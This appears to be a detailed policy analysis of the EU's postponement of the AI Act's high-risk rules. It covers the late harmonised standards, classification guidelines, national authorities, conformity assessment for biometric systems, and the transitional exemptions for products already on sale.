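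Such a quick decision was never realistic, given the state of the standards. A decision in December 2026 would have made the extra delay six months for stand-alone systems and eight for embedded ones, while a decision in the second half of 2027 would have made it close to zero. The length of the delay therefore depends on how soon usable support would have been ready. Any extra delay affects people such as job applicants, whose CVs employers can meanwhile rank with software that nobody has had to check for bias under the Act.

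Some drawbacks of the delay will outlast it, because Article 111 exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. In Council comments, Spain warned that this leaves such systems "devoid of effective regulatory oversight". It proposed requiring all of them to comply by 2 August 2030, the deadline that already applies to systems intended for public authorities (European Union). Spain described this as highly desirable but not a red line, and neither the Council nor Parliament took it up.

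A fixed date makes the exemption easier to exploit because every manufacturer knows years ahead the deadline for selling its first unit. The Commission's proposal would have been only slightly harder to exploit, since it would have given manufacturers at least six months' notice, long enough to bring forward the launch of a nearly finished product.

Along with the long-stop dates, Parliament adopted the shorter gap between the two groups, 8 months instead of the original 12. Makers of embedded systems therefore received the smaller extension, although they often have to fit the AI requirements into an assessment under another product law and may depend on a notified body for it. The shorter gap matters most to companies that sell both kinds of system, because they have four months less between the two deadlines. PPC Land swaps the two original dates, which obscures the change and wrongly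 implies that stand-alone systems gained only 4 months and embedded systems 24.

### Why Parliament took the latest dates

Predictability is a reason to fix a date, but not to choose a late one. A start on 1 December 2026, as in amendment 402, would have been just as predictable as one on 2 December 2027. Parliament's press releases tend to conflate whether to fix a date with how late it should be. The only argument for the later date is that companies needed standards and guidelines that did not yet exist.

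That argument supports some delay, but it does not show that 16 months was the right amount. The Commission had proposed these dates for the worst case, in which support never became adequate. Parliament applied them to all cases without publishing a new estimate of when the standards would be ready. A date in mid-2027 would have been equally certain and shortened the wait, though with a greater risk that companies would have to comply without standards.

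Parliament had a good tactical reason not to seek an earlier date. Inside Privacy pointed out that if the amending law had not entered into force by 2 August 2026, the rules for stand-alone systems would have started that day, probably before the standards and guidelines were in place. Finland had told the other governments in February that slowing the law's passage also reduced predictability, and that companies and public bodies needed notice well before August (European Union). When Parliament voted on 26 March, four months were left for the trilogue, the formal votes and publication. By adopting the Council's dates, Parliament settled the most urgent question before negotiations began. Proposing an earlier date would have reopened that question and risked a deadlock that would have hurt the companies the delay was supposed to help.

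### If the standards are late again

Kokalari called for "stop-the-clock" rules, a common name in Brussels for a law that postpones duties. Parliament's text moves the deadline once and provides no way to move it again. The committees did not take up amendment 97, which would have deferred duties while standards or guidelines were missing, and recital 22a sets no consequence if the Commission fails to deliver. On 2 December 2027, a provider of CV-sorting software will have to comply whether or not a standard exists, as under the Commission's proposal.

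The dates therefore provide certainty only to the extent that companies believe they will hold. The 2024 Act also set fixed dates, but they were postponed because the standards were not ready in time. A company that prepared for August 2026 has seen its competitors gain 16 months, and it may well conclude that waiting is safer next time, especially if the standards are late again. Parliament evidently saw this risk, since recital 22a mentions avoiding further delays.

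Another postponement would require a new amending law, which only the Commission can propose. The first such law took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, and Parliament and the Council agreed on the dates almost from the start. At the same pace, the Commission would have to propose a new delay by late March 2027 for stand-alone systems and by late November 2027 for embedded systems.

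## The standards and guidelines that were not ready

Parliament justified the new dates by saying that companies would not have the standards and guidelines they needed by 2 August 2026. This turned out to be correct. By that day, CEN and CENELEC had published one standard for the high-risk rules, but the Commission had not yet cited it in the Official Journal. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft. It is harder to say whether this justified postponing binding duties, and whether the missing documents will now arrive in time to be useful.

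### The 2023 request and its two deadlines

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. The AI Act was still a proposal then, and its final text appeared in July 2024. The drafters therefore spent much of their first year writing technical rules for articles that Parliament and the Council could still change. Parliament's research service, in a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, gives their first deadline as April 2025.

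The Commission then had to revise the request to match the final Act. It had listed the revision in its 2024 standardisation programme, according to the Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, but issued it only in June 2025, after the first deadline had passed. The new deadline was the end of August.

Nobody can have expected the standards bodies to meet the deadline. The most advanced draft, on quality management, did not go out for public comment until October 2025, when the risk management standard was still a working draft. By the summer of 2025, a year before the first high-risk rules were due to start, the Commission had good reason to know that most of the standards would come too late, and it proposed the delay in November.

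### Why the drafts were late

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee on artificial intelligence that they set up in 2021. The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Experts from companies, universities and NGOs take part in the drafting. Broad participation makes a standard more legitimate, especially one that affects fundamental rights, but writing a text that so many people can accept takes time.

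JTC 21 also had much other work. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, reports 18 published documents and 35 under development in July 2026. The standard on risk management was still unfinished by then, although the committee had completed one on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

The requirement of robustness shows how difficult the subject itself is. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. It can be tested only after someone specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and which disturbances the system should withstand.

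Both depend on the use, so no single error rate is right for every system. A video filter for children should block some acceptable videos rather than let a harmful one through. The operator of a system that detects shoplifters may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. If CV-sorting software wrongly rejects a good applicant, that person loses a chance at a job, while wrongly keeping a weak one wastes a few minutes of the recruiter's time.

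The Commission's request allows for standards specific to a sector or use, but JTC 21 has concentrated on general ones. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards are enough on their own. They expect overly general guidance to leave the difficult interpretation to providers, which risks arbitrary results. They propose adding standards for particular fields and a shared collection of tests and benchmarks that providers can add to. The idea is sensible, but it would mean more drafting for a committee that is already late.

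### The attempt to speed up

In mid-October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two changes to the usual procedure, meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026:

- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups that normally write the text would see these drafts for information and final comments.
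- If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the bodies would skip the formal vote that normally follows. JTC 21 would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing right after publication.

Under the second measure, the first edition may still contain flaws that commenters found during the enquiry, and a company that builds its procedures around that edition may have to change them soon afterwards. Even so, an imperfect standard is probably more useful than none to companies facing a fixed date.

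Even on schedule, the standards would have arrived two to five months after the original application date for stand-alone systems. So even before the Commission made its proposal, the rules would have had to be delayed or start applying without standards.

JTC 21 held its plenary meeting in Copenhagen from 18 to 21 November, the same week the Commission proposed to postpone the duties. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, which gives the European trade union confederation's account of the meeting, reports that the Commission stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue standards". Some drafts were much further along than others.

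### One standard from draft to citation

The quality management standard is the only one to have completed every step, so it is the best available guide to how long the others will take. It was called prEN 18286 during drafting and became EN 18286 on publication, because the prefix "pr" marks a draft.

CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the enquiry and vote dates. The adoption and citation dates are in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

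| Step | What happens | Date for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | JTC 21's experts agree on a text | Until October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies and stakeholders comment on the draft | From October 2025 |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies approve or reject the final text | Closed on 11 June 2026 |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC adopt and issue the standard | July 2026 |
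| Review | The Commission checks the standard against the Act | July to October 2026 |
| Citation | The Commission publishes the reference in the Official Journal | In effect from 14 October 2026 |

The process took about twelve months from enquiry to citation. The catalogue entry records a formal vote, so the bodies apparently did not use their new shortcut. Even so, the vote closed almost six months before the due date in the catalogue.

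In its review, the European Commission examines the substance of each standard and cites it only if it accurately reflects the Act. Sources give different dates for EN 18286 because they count from different steps. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced a published "harmonized" standard on 30 July, while Parliament's research service dates publication to October. The October date matters more to a provider because only a citation in the Official Journal brings the presumption of conformity.

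CEN-CENELEC also claims in its announcement that the standard "changes everything", which is an exaggeration. EN 18286 is about how a provider runs its organisation. The October 2025 draft has clauses on responsibilities, data management, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Annexes match its clauses to two international management standards, ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that already follows one of these can extend its existing management system. A maker of medical devices can likewise build the requirements into its existing quality system.

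A provider of CV-sorting software can use the draft standard EN 18286 to decide who signs off a new version and what records to keep. The provider needs other standards to find out how much bias in the rankings is too much. The draft includes an annex on how EN 18286 relates to those other standards, most of which do not exist yet.

### The other standards in late 2026

As of 21 October 2026, all the other standards for high-risk systems were still under development, according to Parliament's research service. The table matches the main drafts in Portail Qualité's July list to the articles of the Act. The catalogue entries or the drafts give more detail on three of them: CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* on cybersecurity, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on logging, the automatic recording of events while a system runs.

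| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Unfinished; went to public enquiry in May 2026 |
| Data quality and governance (Article 10) | prEN 18284 | Unfinished |
| Bias (Article 10) | prEN 18283 | Unfinished |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Unfinished; probably went to public enquiry in mid-2026 |
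| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | Unfinished |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | Unfinished |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | prEN 18281, for computer vision only | Unfinished; no general draft on the list |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Unfinished; went to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | prEN 18285 | Unfinished |

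The entry for logging is inferred from a Slovenian edition of the draft dated July 2026. Slovenia's standards body issued similar editions of the quality management and cybersecurity drafts for their enquiries.

The gap for accuracy and robustness may be smaller than it looks, because Portail Qualité lists only the main drafts and JTC 21 can also adopt international standards. One of these, ISO/IEC 23282, covers the accuracy of systems that process language and would suit CV-sorting software, but it was also still under development in July.

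The cybersecurity draft shows what providers are waiting for. It covers five kinds of problem, including attacks that corrupt the training data and inputs designed to make the system fail. Text hidden in a CV to raise its ranking would be an input of this kind. For most of these problems, the draft has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. It also covers testing. Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation, so providers will have to defend some of their own decisions even once the standard is finished.

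The forecast publication date for this standard is already later than the target of late 2026. It may slip further, since the draft reached the enquiry stage more than eight months after the due date in the catalogue.

### The classification guidelines

Companies also lacked an official explanation of who has to comply. Guidelines on high-risk classification were due by 2 February 2026 under Article 6(5). The Commission was solely responsible for them, with no role for CEN or CENELEC, and the Act's text had by then been final for a year and a half.

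The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, three and a half months late. Its three parts cover general principles, products under Annex I and uses under Annex III. The draft's examples are meant to cover every area, but the Commission does not treat them as exhaustive and may update them.

The draft deals only with whether a system is high-risk, and guidance on the duties themselves is to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). A provider of CV-sorting software can therefore use the draft to decide whether it has to test for bias, but not how to do so.

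The Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). Had the original application date stood, the rules for stand-alone systems would have started ten days after the consultation closed. The Commission must also return the text to the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, before adopting it, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

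The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy and *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. It had apparently not published one as of early December. Part of the remaining work is making sure that the draft's examples for products still fit the definition of a safety component, which Parliament and the Council changed through the amending law in July, two months after the draft appeared.

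The draft is already useful. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, expects supervisory authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it will need to document its reasons well. But the draft's examples may change, so a company with a borderline product takes a risk if it relies on one to decide whether to spend heavily.

If the final text does appear at the end of December 2026, providers of stand-alone systems will have 11 months to use it, compared with six in the original timetable. Providers of embedded systems will have 19 months instead of 18. The new dates therefore more than make up for the Commission's delay on this document.

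### The national authorities

In recital 22 of its position, Parliament also cited delays with national authorities as a reason for the postponement. This became recital 40 of the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). In recital 2 of that law, Parliament and the Council add that the arrangements for conformity assessment were late at national level as well.

Member states need two kinds of authority, and both were due by August 2025. Market surveillance authorities check systems that are on sale and can act against a provider that breaks the rules. Notifying authorities designate the notified bodies.

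A missing notifying authority can stop a company from complying, because an outside body may assess AI systems under the Act only if such an authority has designated it. This matters for many embedded systems and for some biometric ones, where the absence of harmonised standards makes an outside assessment compulsory.

For most stand-alone systems the argument is much weaker. A provider of CV-sorting software assesses its own product and needs nobody's permission to sell it. If its country has no market surveillance authority, the company can still test for bias and write its documentation, but nobody will check that work. Postponing the company's duty does little to solve this enforcement problem. Uneven enforcement is still unfair to companies in countries that met the deadline, because they would face inspections that competitors elsewhere would not.

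This part of the justification is also awkward, because governments missed a deadline they had agreed to and then, in the Council, approved a law that cited this failure as a reason to relieve companies of their own deadline. The Commission could instead have taken the late governments to the Court of Justice, although a case would probably have lasted beyond August 2026. Naming an authority is also a much smaller task than writing ten technical standards, and it is hard to see why it should take another 16 months.

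### Whether missing standards justify a delay

Since standards are voluntary, companies can comply without them. On this view, Parliament and the Council made the start date of a binding law depend on an optional aid. They also gave some influence over that date to JTC 21, a committee in which companies bound by the law take part. There is no evidence that anyone in JTC 21 deliberately delayed the work, but a company that dislikes the high-risk rules now has less reason to finish the standards quickly.

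The EU's treatment of general-purpose AI models supports this objection. The duties for their providers began to apply in August 2025 without any harmonised standards. Parliament's research service notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any. The Commission points providers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. If missing standards were a sufficient reason to postpone duties, the EU should have postponed these too.

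A small number of well-funded companies develop general-purpose models, and they had a code written for them. The high-risk rules apply to a far larger and more varied group, including start-ups and public bodies, which had no such code. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance. It draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing.

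The main reply to the objection is that complying without the standard costs more. The Commission's estimate of 34% extra is shaky, but costs would surely rise, since a company that develops its own method may have to replace it when the standard appears. Small companies suffer most because they cannot spread the cost over many products.

The other concern is that national authorities could apply the rules differently. Suppose a provider sells the same CV-sorting software in Spain and Denmark. One authority might accept a single accuracy figure for all applicants, while the other might require separate figures for women and men. If the provider followed a cited standard, both authorities would have to presume that the provider met the requirements covered by that standard. In recital 40, Parliament and the Council give the risk of "uneven application of the rules across Member States" as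 a reason for having support ready in time.

A finished standard may reduce this risk less than companies hope. If general standards leave the choice of tests and thresholds to providers, as Tamponi and colleagues fear, two authorities can still disagree about whether a provider chose well. Companies also have to buy standards, which are under copyright.

On balance, the missing standards are a good reason to postpone the technical requirements by some months, because a provider cannot sensibly commit to a measure of bias in August if a different one may become the European standard the following spring. But they are a poor reason to postpone duties that need no standard. Amendment 95 in Parliament would have kept the original date for those duties.

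The EU could also have kept the duties and delayed the fines, as it did for general-purpose models. Their providers had duties from August 2025 but faced no fines under the Act for the first year. Doing the same for high-risk systems would have obliged providers to start testing in 2026 without fining those that honestly chose the wrong method. It would have reduced providers' costs less than delaying the duties, and customers could still have refused to buy products that did not comply. But it would have given job applicants some protection in the meantime. Neither the Commission nor Parliament seems to have considered it seriously.

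### Why the Commission did not write common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write common specifications itself when standards are late. CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline, which is one of the situations the article covers, but the Commission proposed a delay instead.

In recital 40 of the amending law, Parliament and the Council list "standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" as the support that was late, but they do not explain why it was late. Only CEN and CENELEC could deliver the standards. The Commission could have written the rest, so the delay was partly due to the Commission not using its own powers.

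The Commission may have had a legal reason for not adopting common specifications. Article 41 allows them only if, among other conditions, the Commission does not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period. From October 2025 the standards bodies were promising the whole set by the end of 2026, which made that condition difficult to meet. A company that disliked the specifications could have challenged them in court on this point.

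The practical obstacles were probably just as important. The Commission would have had to answer the same questions about bias and robustness that had delayed JTC 21, with fewer specialists. The people best able to help were already working on the standards, so having them draft specifications too would have slowed that work. Providers that had adapted to the specifications might have had to adapt again once the standards replaced them.

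These are good reasons not to write specifications for every requirement, but they are less convincing for the few subjects furthest behind. For example, the Commission could have started with a short text on bias testing in late 2025 and dropped it if JTC 21 caught up.

The option is still open, but time is short for stand-alone systems. The Commission has to draft the text, consult on it and get it past a committee of member states. If it waits until autumn 2027 to see which standards are missing, it will miss the December date.

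### How much time the dates leave

The fixed dates help providers only if the standards appear early enough to use. The Commission's proposal included waiting periods of 6 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for embedded ones, which give a rough measure of how much time is enough. To leave that much time before the fixed dates, the Commission has to cite the standards by 2 June 2027 for stand-alone systems and by 2 August 2027 for embedded ones.

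The table gives estimates of when it will do so, assuming each standard takes the same twelve months from enquiry to citation as EN 18286.

| Standard | Start of enquiry | Citation | Time before 2 December 2027 | Time before 2 August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | October 2025 | October 2026 (actual) | 13 months | 21 months |
| Risk management | May 2026 | About May 2027 | About 7 months | About 15 months |
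| Cybersecurity | May 2026 | About May 2027 | About 7 months | About 15 months |
| Any draft whose enquiry starts in December 2026 | December 2026 | About December 2027 | None | About 8 months |

The standards on risk management and cybersecurity should therefore arrive just in time for stand-alone systems and well ahead of time for embedded ones. The forecast for cybersecurity is slightly better than the table shows. The Commission will cite that standard in April if CEN and CENELEC publish it in January and the review again takes about three months.

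The outlook is worse for other subjects. At the pace of EN 18286, a draft had to enter its enquiry by June 2026 to leave six months before the application date for stand-alone systems, and by August 2026 to leave a year before the date for embedded ones. Any draft that missed those months now depends on the shortcut of skipping the formal vote, which should save some time, though nobody has yet shown how much. The Commission could also find fault with a standard during its review and send it back.

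Providers can start work before the citation. Drafts are on sale from the enquiry onwards, and most of the work, such as collecting data about how a system performs for different groups of applicants, will be useful whatever the final wording. But the details may change. The cover of each draft warns that it is "subject to change without notice", and a company that has run a year of tests with one measure might have to repeat them with another.

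Makers of embedded systems have more time, but they are also waiting for more documents. Under an addition to Article 40, the Commission must request a further set of standards or similar documents to help companies comply with the AI Act and a product law together. The drafters are to base these on AI Act standards that the Commission has already cited, so for most subjects they cannot finish before 2027. Enquiry, publication and review would take another year, so few are likely to be ready by August 2028. The Commission has also promised guidance for product makers by August 2027.

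Providers of stand-alone systems therefore have the least spare time, because their date is earlier. If CEN and CENELEC had met their target of late 2026, a start in mid-2027 would have left providers the six months the Commission thought they needed. The December date added about five months, but delays to the drafts that are still behind have probably used them up already.

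## A biometric system and the December 2027 date

Late standards raise costs for most providers of stand-alone systems. They also change the procedure for providers of biometric systems, who must have an outside body check their product if they cannot follow a full set of standards.

Suppose a company sells police forces and private firms, such as stadium operators, software that finds people in recorded video. A user might upload a photograph and have the software compare it with every face in a week of footage from a railway station, then list the likely matches. The Act calls this post-remote biometric identification. "Remote" means that the software works at a distance, usually without the people being identified taking part, and "post" means that the search happens later rather than live.

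### High-risk and banned uses of biometrics

Point 1 of Annex III covers three kinds of biometric system: remote identification, categorisation by sensitive or protected attributes, and emotion recognition. According to Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*, this point excludes systems that only confirm people are who they claim to be. A passport gate that compares a traveller with their passport photo is therefore not high-risk under this point, while the video search software is.

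The point applies only to uses that other law permits, so high-risk status does not make a use legal. Some biometric uses have been illegal under Article 5 since 2 February 2025, and Biometric Update's *EU publishes rollout schedule for AI Act* lists the main ones. The table compares them with the uses that remain legal but high-risk.

| | Banned since 2 February 2025 | High-risk, with rules from 2 December 2027 |
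|---|---|---|
| Identification | Live identification in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions | Searches of recorded video; live identification under one of the exceptions |
| Categorisation | Inferring race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data | Inferring other protected attributes, such as age or disability |
| Emotion recognition | At work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Elsewhere, for example in shops or at borders |

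Article 5 also bans AI systems that build face databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the web or from CCTV. Police may run the video search against their own photographs of suspects, but the company would break a rule that already applies if it offered a ready-made database of faces scraped from social media.

### What the company and its customers can put off

The delay covers the first three of Chapter III's five sections. For this software, those sections include the general duties on risk management, training data and documentation, as well as several duties that Parliament and the Council wrote specifically for remote identification.

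Two of them concern the design of the software, so they fall on the company:

- The software must log every search: when it took place, which database the operator used, which images produced a match, and who checked the result.
- The design must ensure that nobody acts on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may exempt police and border authorities if it treats this as disproportionate.

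Police customers who use the software to look for a particular suspect or convicted person must get authorisation from a court or similar authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. myctrl.tools' *Article 26.10* gives the wording, which contains a large exception for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the crime. Police would not need authorisation to identify an unknown man in footage of a robbery, but they would need it to trace him through a week of station footage once they know who he is. Under the same article, police may not search footage without any link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person, or take a decision that harms someone legally based on a match alone.

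Public bodies must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use the software. In it, they describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, and who will supervise it and handle complaints. Among private companies, the duty applies to those that provide public services and, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, to users of systems that rate creditworthiness or price insurance. A stadium operator would normally not have to complete an assessment, even after December 2027.

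The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises parts of the Act, is supposed to provide a questionnaire to make these assessments easier. But that task is in Article 27, which the delay also covers. Parliament and the Council exempted only the classification guidelines in Article 6(5) from the delay. Strictly speaking, the AI Office therefore has no duty to produce the questionnaire until 2 December 2027, the day police forces start to need it, though it can publish one earlier.

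### What still applies

The bans in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50 remain in force. The Article 50 duties started on 2 August 2026, and White & Case point out that the deferral does not affect them. A shop that uses emotion recognition has to tell its customers under Article 50, but there is no matching duty for identification software.

Data protection law gives people more protection in the meantime. A private firm needs a specific legal ground to process biometric data that identifies people, and police may process such data only where strictly necessary. Both must assess the risks to people beforehand if those risks are likely to be high, as with face searches in a busy station. This data protection impact assessment overlaps so much with the fundamental rights impact assessment that the European Union now lets deployers copy or cross-reference parts of it.

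The overlap makes the delay less serious than a list of postponed duties suggests, but it does not remove the problem. According to Article 26 on Springlex, deployers must base their data protection assessment on the information that the Act obliges providers to supply, which includes the system's accuracy. Until December 2027, a police force has to do the assessment but has no right under the Act to that information. A careful force will use the contract to ask for the figures.

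The delay also excludes the last two sections of Chapter III, which cover conformity assessment and registration in the EU database. These sections have formally applied since August 2026 at the latest. In practice the company can do little with them yet, because the rules that make its software high-risk and the requirements it would be assessed against are postponed.

### The live searches that depend on a postponed assessment

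Article 5(2) has applied since February 2025, but it relies on Article 27, which, because of the delay, will apply only from December 2027. Article 5(2) sets conditions for the exceptional cases in which police may use real-time biometric identification in public places, such as the search for a kidnapping victim. One condition is that the police have completed a fundamental rights impact assessment as described in Article 27.

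The 2024 timetable already contained this mismatch, which would have lasted 18 months, until August 2026. With the delay, it will last 34 months, until December 2027. During that time, a police force could argue that it has no assessment to complete because the article providing for the assessment does not yet apply.

The condition probably still applies. Article 5(2) itself makes the assessment a precondition and refers to Article 27 only for its content. Parliament and the Council amended other parts of Article 5 in July 2026 but left this paragraph unchanged, which would be odd if they had meant to suspend one of its safeguards. Suspending it would also have given police fewer conditions to meet in the first years of the ban than later. Still, Parliament and the Council could have settled the matter by adding one sentence to the amending law.

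Article 5(2) covers only live identification, so it does not protect people in recorded footage. A police force that scans faces live at a station must, on the better reading, do the assessment now, while a force that searches the previous day's footage from the same station can wait until December 2027. The Act's recitals treat minor delays as live use, so police cannot avoid the rule by running the search a few minutes late.

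### When a biometrics company may assess itself

From December 2027 the company has to complete a conformity assessment before it sells a new product. The European Commission's *Article 43* describes two procedures for biometrics. In the first, called internal control, the company checks its own quality management, documentation and development process, and declares that the software complies. In the second, a notified body audits the quality management and examines the technical documentation. The notified body can demand access to the training data and run its own tests if the company's tests are not convincing. Its certificate lasts at most four years.

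The company may choose between the two only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where these exist, to show that it meets the technical requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III. It must use a notified body if neither exists or if it has applied only part of a standard. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body checks only the restricted part.

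In early December 2026 the company would have had to use an outside check, because the only standard the Commission had cited was on quality management, which is a duty under Section 3 and not one of the requirements in Section 2. Even if most of the other standards arrive during 2027, a single missing subject, such as bias, would probably make the outside check compulsory.

A provider of CV-sorting software does not face this problem, because providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III assess their own systems whether or not they follow standards. The Commission may later extend the notified-body procedure to these systems, but it has to consider whether the notified bodies could handle the work.

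| Product | Standards applied in full | Standards missing or applied in part |
|---|---|---|
| Video search for private firms | Self-assessment or notified body, as the company prefers | Notified body |
| Video search for police | Self-assessment or market surveillance authority, as the company prefers | Market surveillance authority |
| CV-sorting software | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |

Police software has its own row because the company cannot choose the notified body. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The late naming of national authorities is therefore a much better reason for delay here than for hiring software, since the company could not finish its assessment without an authority. The arrangement is also slightly uncomfortable, because the authority that approves the software would later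 have to decide whether it breaks the rules.

For private customers, the difficulty is more likely to be the limited capacity of notified bodies. A notified body may assess only the types of system for which its government has designated it. The amending law has a code for each of the three biometric types (remote identification is AIB 0201) and further codes for the underlying technology, such as software that processes images and video. Existing notified bodies for products such as medical devices may assess AI in those products for a transitional period, but this permission does not cover biometrics.

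Because the date is fixed, the company knows when it must comply. Unlike a provider of hiring software, though, it does not know which procedure it will have to go through. If it books a notified body in early 2027, it may pay for a check that new standards make unnecessary. If it waits until the autumn to see which standards the Commission has cited, it may not find a notified body with time before December.

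Once the standards are complete, companies will be able to certify face recognition software themselves, including software for the police. The people who worry most about these systems may therefore not want the standards finished quickly.

### A trial self-certification

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tested what such a self-assessment might involve, using an emotion recognition system from the art installation RIOT. A webcam reads the viewer's face, and the film changes with the viewer's mood. Emotion recognition falls under the same point of Annex III as the video search.

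With no harmonised standards to follow, they used a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue covers six aspects of trustworthy AI, of which they examined reliability and fairness. The original software was no longer maintained, so they rebuilt it, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again.

The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right 53.88% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. But its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%. Its entropy, which measures how evenly it spread probability across the four categories, was 1.38, and the maximum is 1.386. The model therefore gave its chosen answer barely more probability than the others. The earlier documentation reported accuracy but did not reveal how low the model's confidence was.

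The data also lacked the age, sex and ethnicity of the people in the pictures, so nobody could test whether the system worked equally well for everyone. Autischer and colleagues used another AI tool to estimate these attributes, added a third set of images, and trained a larger model.

| | Rebuilt model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
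| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The improved model passed on both aspects. Its accuracy was about 70% for white faces and 62% for Black faces, a gap of 7.85 percentage points that the researchers considered acceptable. For people over 70, accuracy was 45.61%, worse than the old model's overall score. The researchers could not find more pictures of older people, and accepted the result because older people are not the installation's main audience. They add that the problem would have to be solved before certification for other uses.

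The developers made these judgements honestly, but they were assessing their own system. The pass mark for accuracy was 60%, which does not come from the Act. An outside assessor might have found the gap between ethnic groups unacceptable, or asked why the model's average confidence is 79% when its accuracy is 68%. The fairness figures also depend on the tool that estimated each person's age and ethnicity. A company selling to the police would have stronger reasons than three researchers to find its own results acceptable.

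The researchers stress that the exercise did not amount to legal compliance. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, it leaves out formal steps such as the EU declaration of conformity, and the researchers had covered only a third of it. Under Article 43(1), a provider that relied on the catalogue would still need a notified body.

However, the trial weakens the case for a long delay. Without any standard to follow, the researchers found that their training data had no demographic labels and that their model performed close to chance, and they fixed much of both problems. Providers could do similar work now, although they cannot yet know whether an authority will accept a gap of eight points.

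### A first sale on 1 November 2027

If the company sells its first licence to a stadium operator on 1 November 2027, a month before the Act's high-risk rules start to apply, Article 111(2) exempts that copy from them unless the design changes significantly on or after 2 December 2027.

Recital 39 of the amending law keeps the Commission's rule that one unit lawfully sold in time exempts later units of the same type and model. The company could therefore sell an identical copy to another stadium in 2029, or in 2035. This is generous because EU product rules usually apply according to when each unit went on the market, not when the model did. The exemption for later units appears only in a recital, so a court could in theory read Article 111(2) more narrowly, but that would contradict the declared intention of Parliament and the Council.

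The exemption also covers customers, because Article 111(2) refers to "operators", a term that includes deployers. A private firm that buys an exempt copy in 2029 has none of the high-risk duties for that copy, such as following the provider's instructions or assigning competent people to oversee it.

By moving the cut-off from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, Parliament and the Council added every product that first goes on sale in the 16 months between:

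| First unit sold | Under the 2024 dates | Under the current dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | Exempt | Exempt |
| 1 November 2026 | Must comply | Exempt |
| 1 November 2027 | Must comply | Exempt |
| 2 December 2027 | Must comply | Must comply |

The companies get 16 more months to launch exempt products, and the exemption has no end date for products with private customers.

Products intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, gives 31 December 2030 for these products, but in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, that date applies to components of the EU's own large databases, such as those for visas and asylum.

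For the police, the delay can be much longer than 16 months. Under the 2024 dates, a force that bought the new software on 1 November 2027 would have needed authorisation for its searches from the start. Now it has until 2 August 2030, 33 months later. For a product launched in August 2026, the delay is four years.

#### When an update ends the exemption

The exemption's value depends on what counts as a significant change in design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) paraphrases it as a substantial modification, the Act's term for changes that require a new conformity assessment. The Act's original recitals treat the two terms as equivalent in substance. Recital 39 is less clear because it lets sales continue as long as the design "remains unchanged" but also provides that a significant change ends the exemption. A small change would therefore end the exemption under the first wording but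 not the second.

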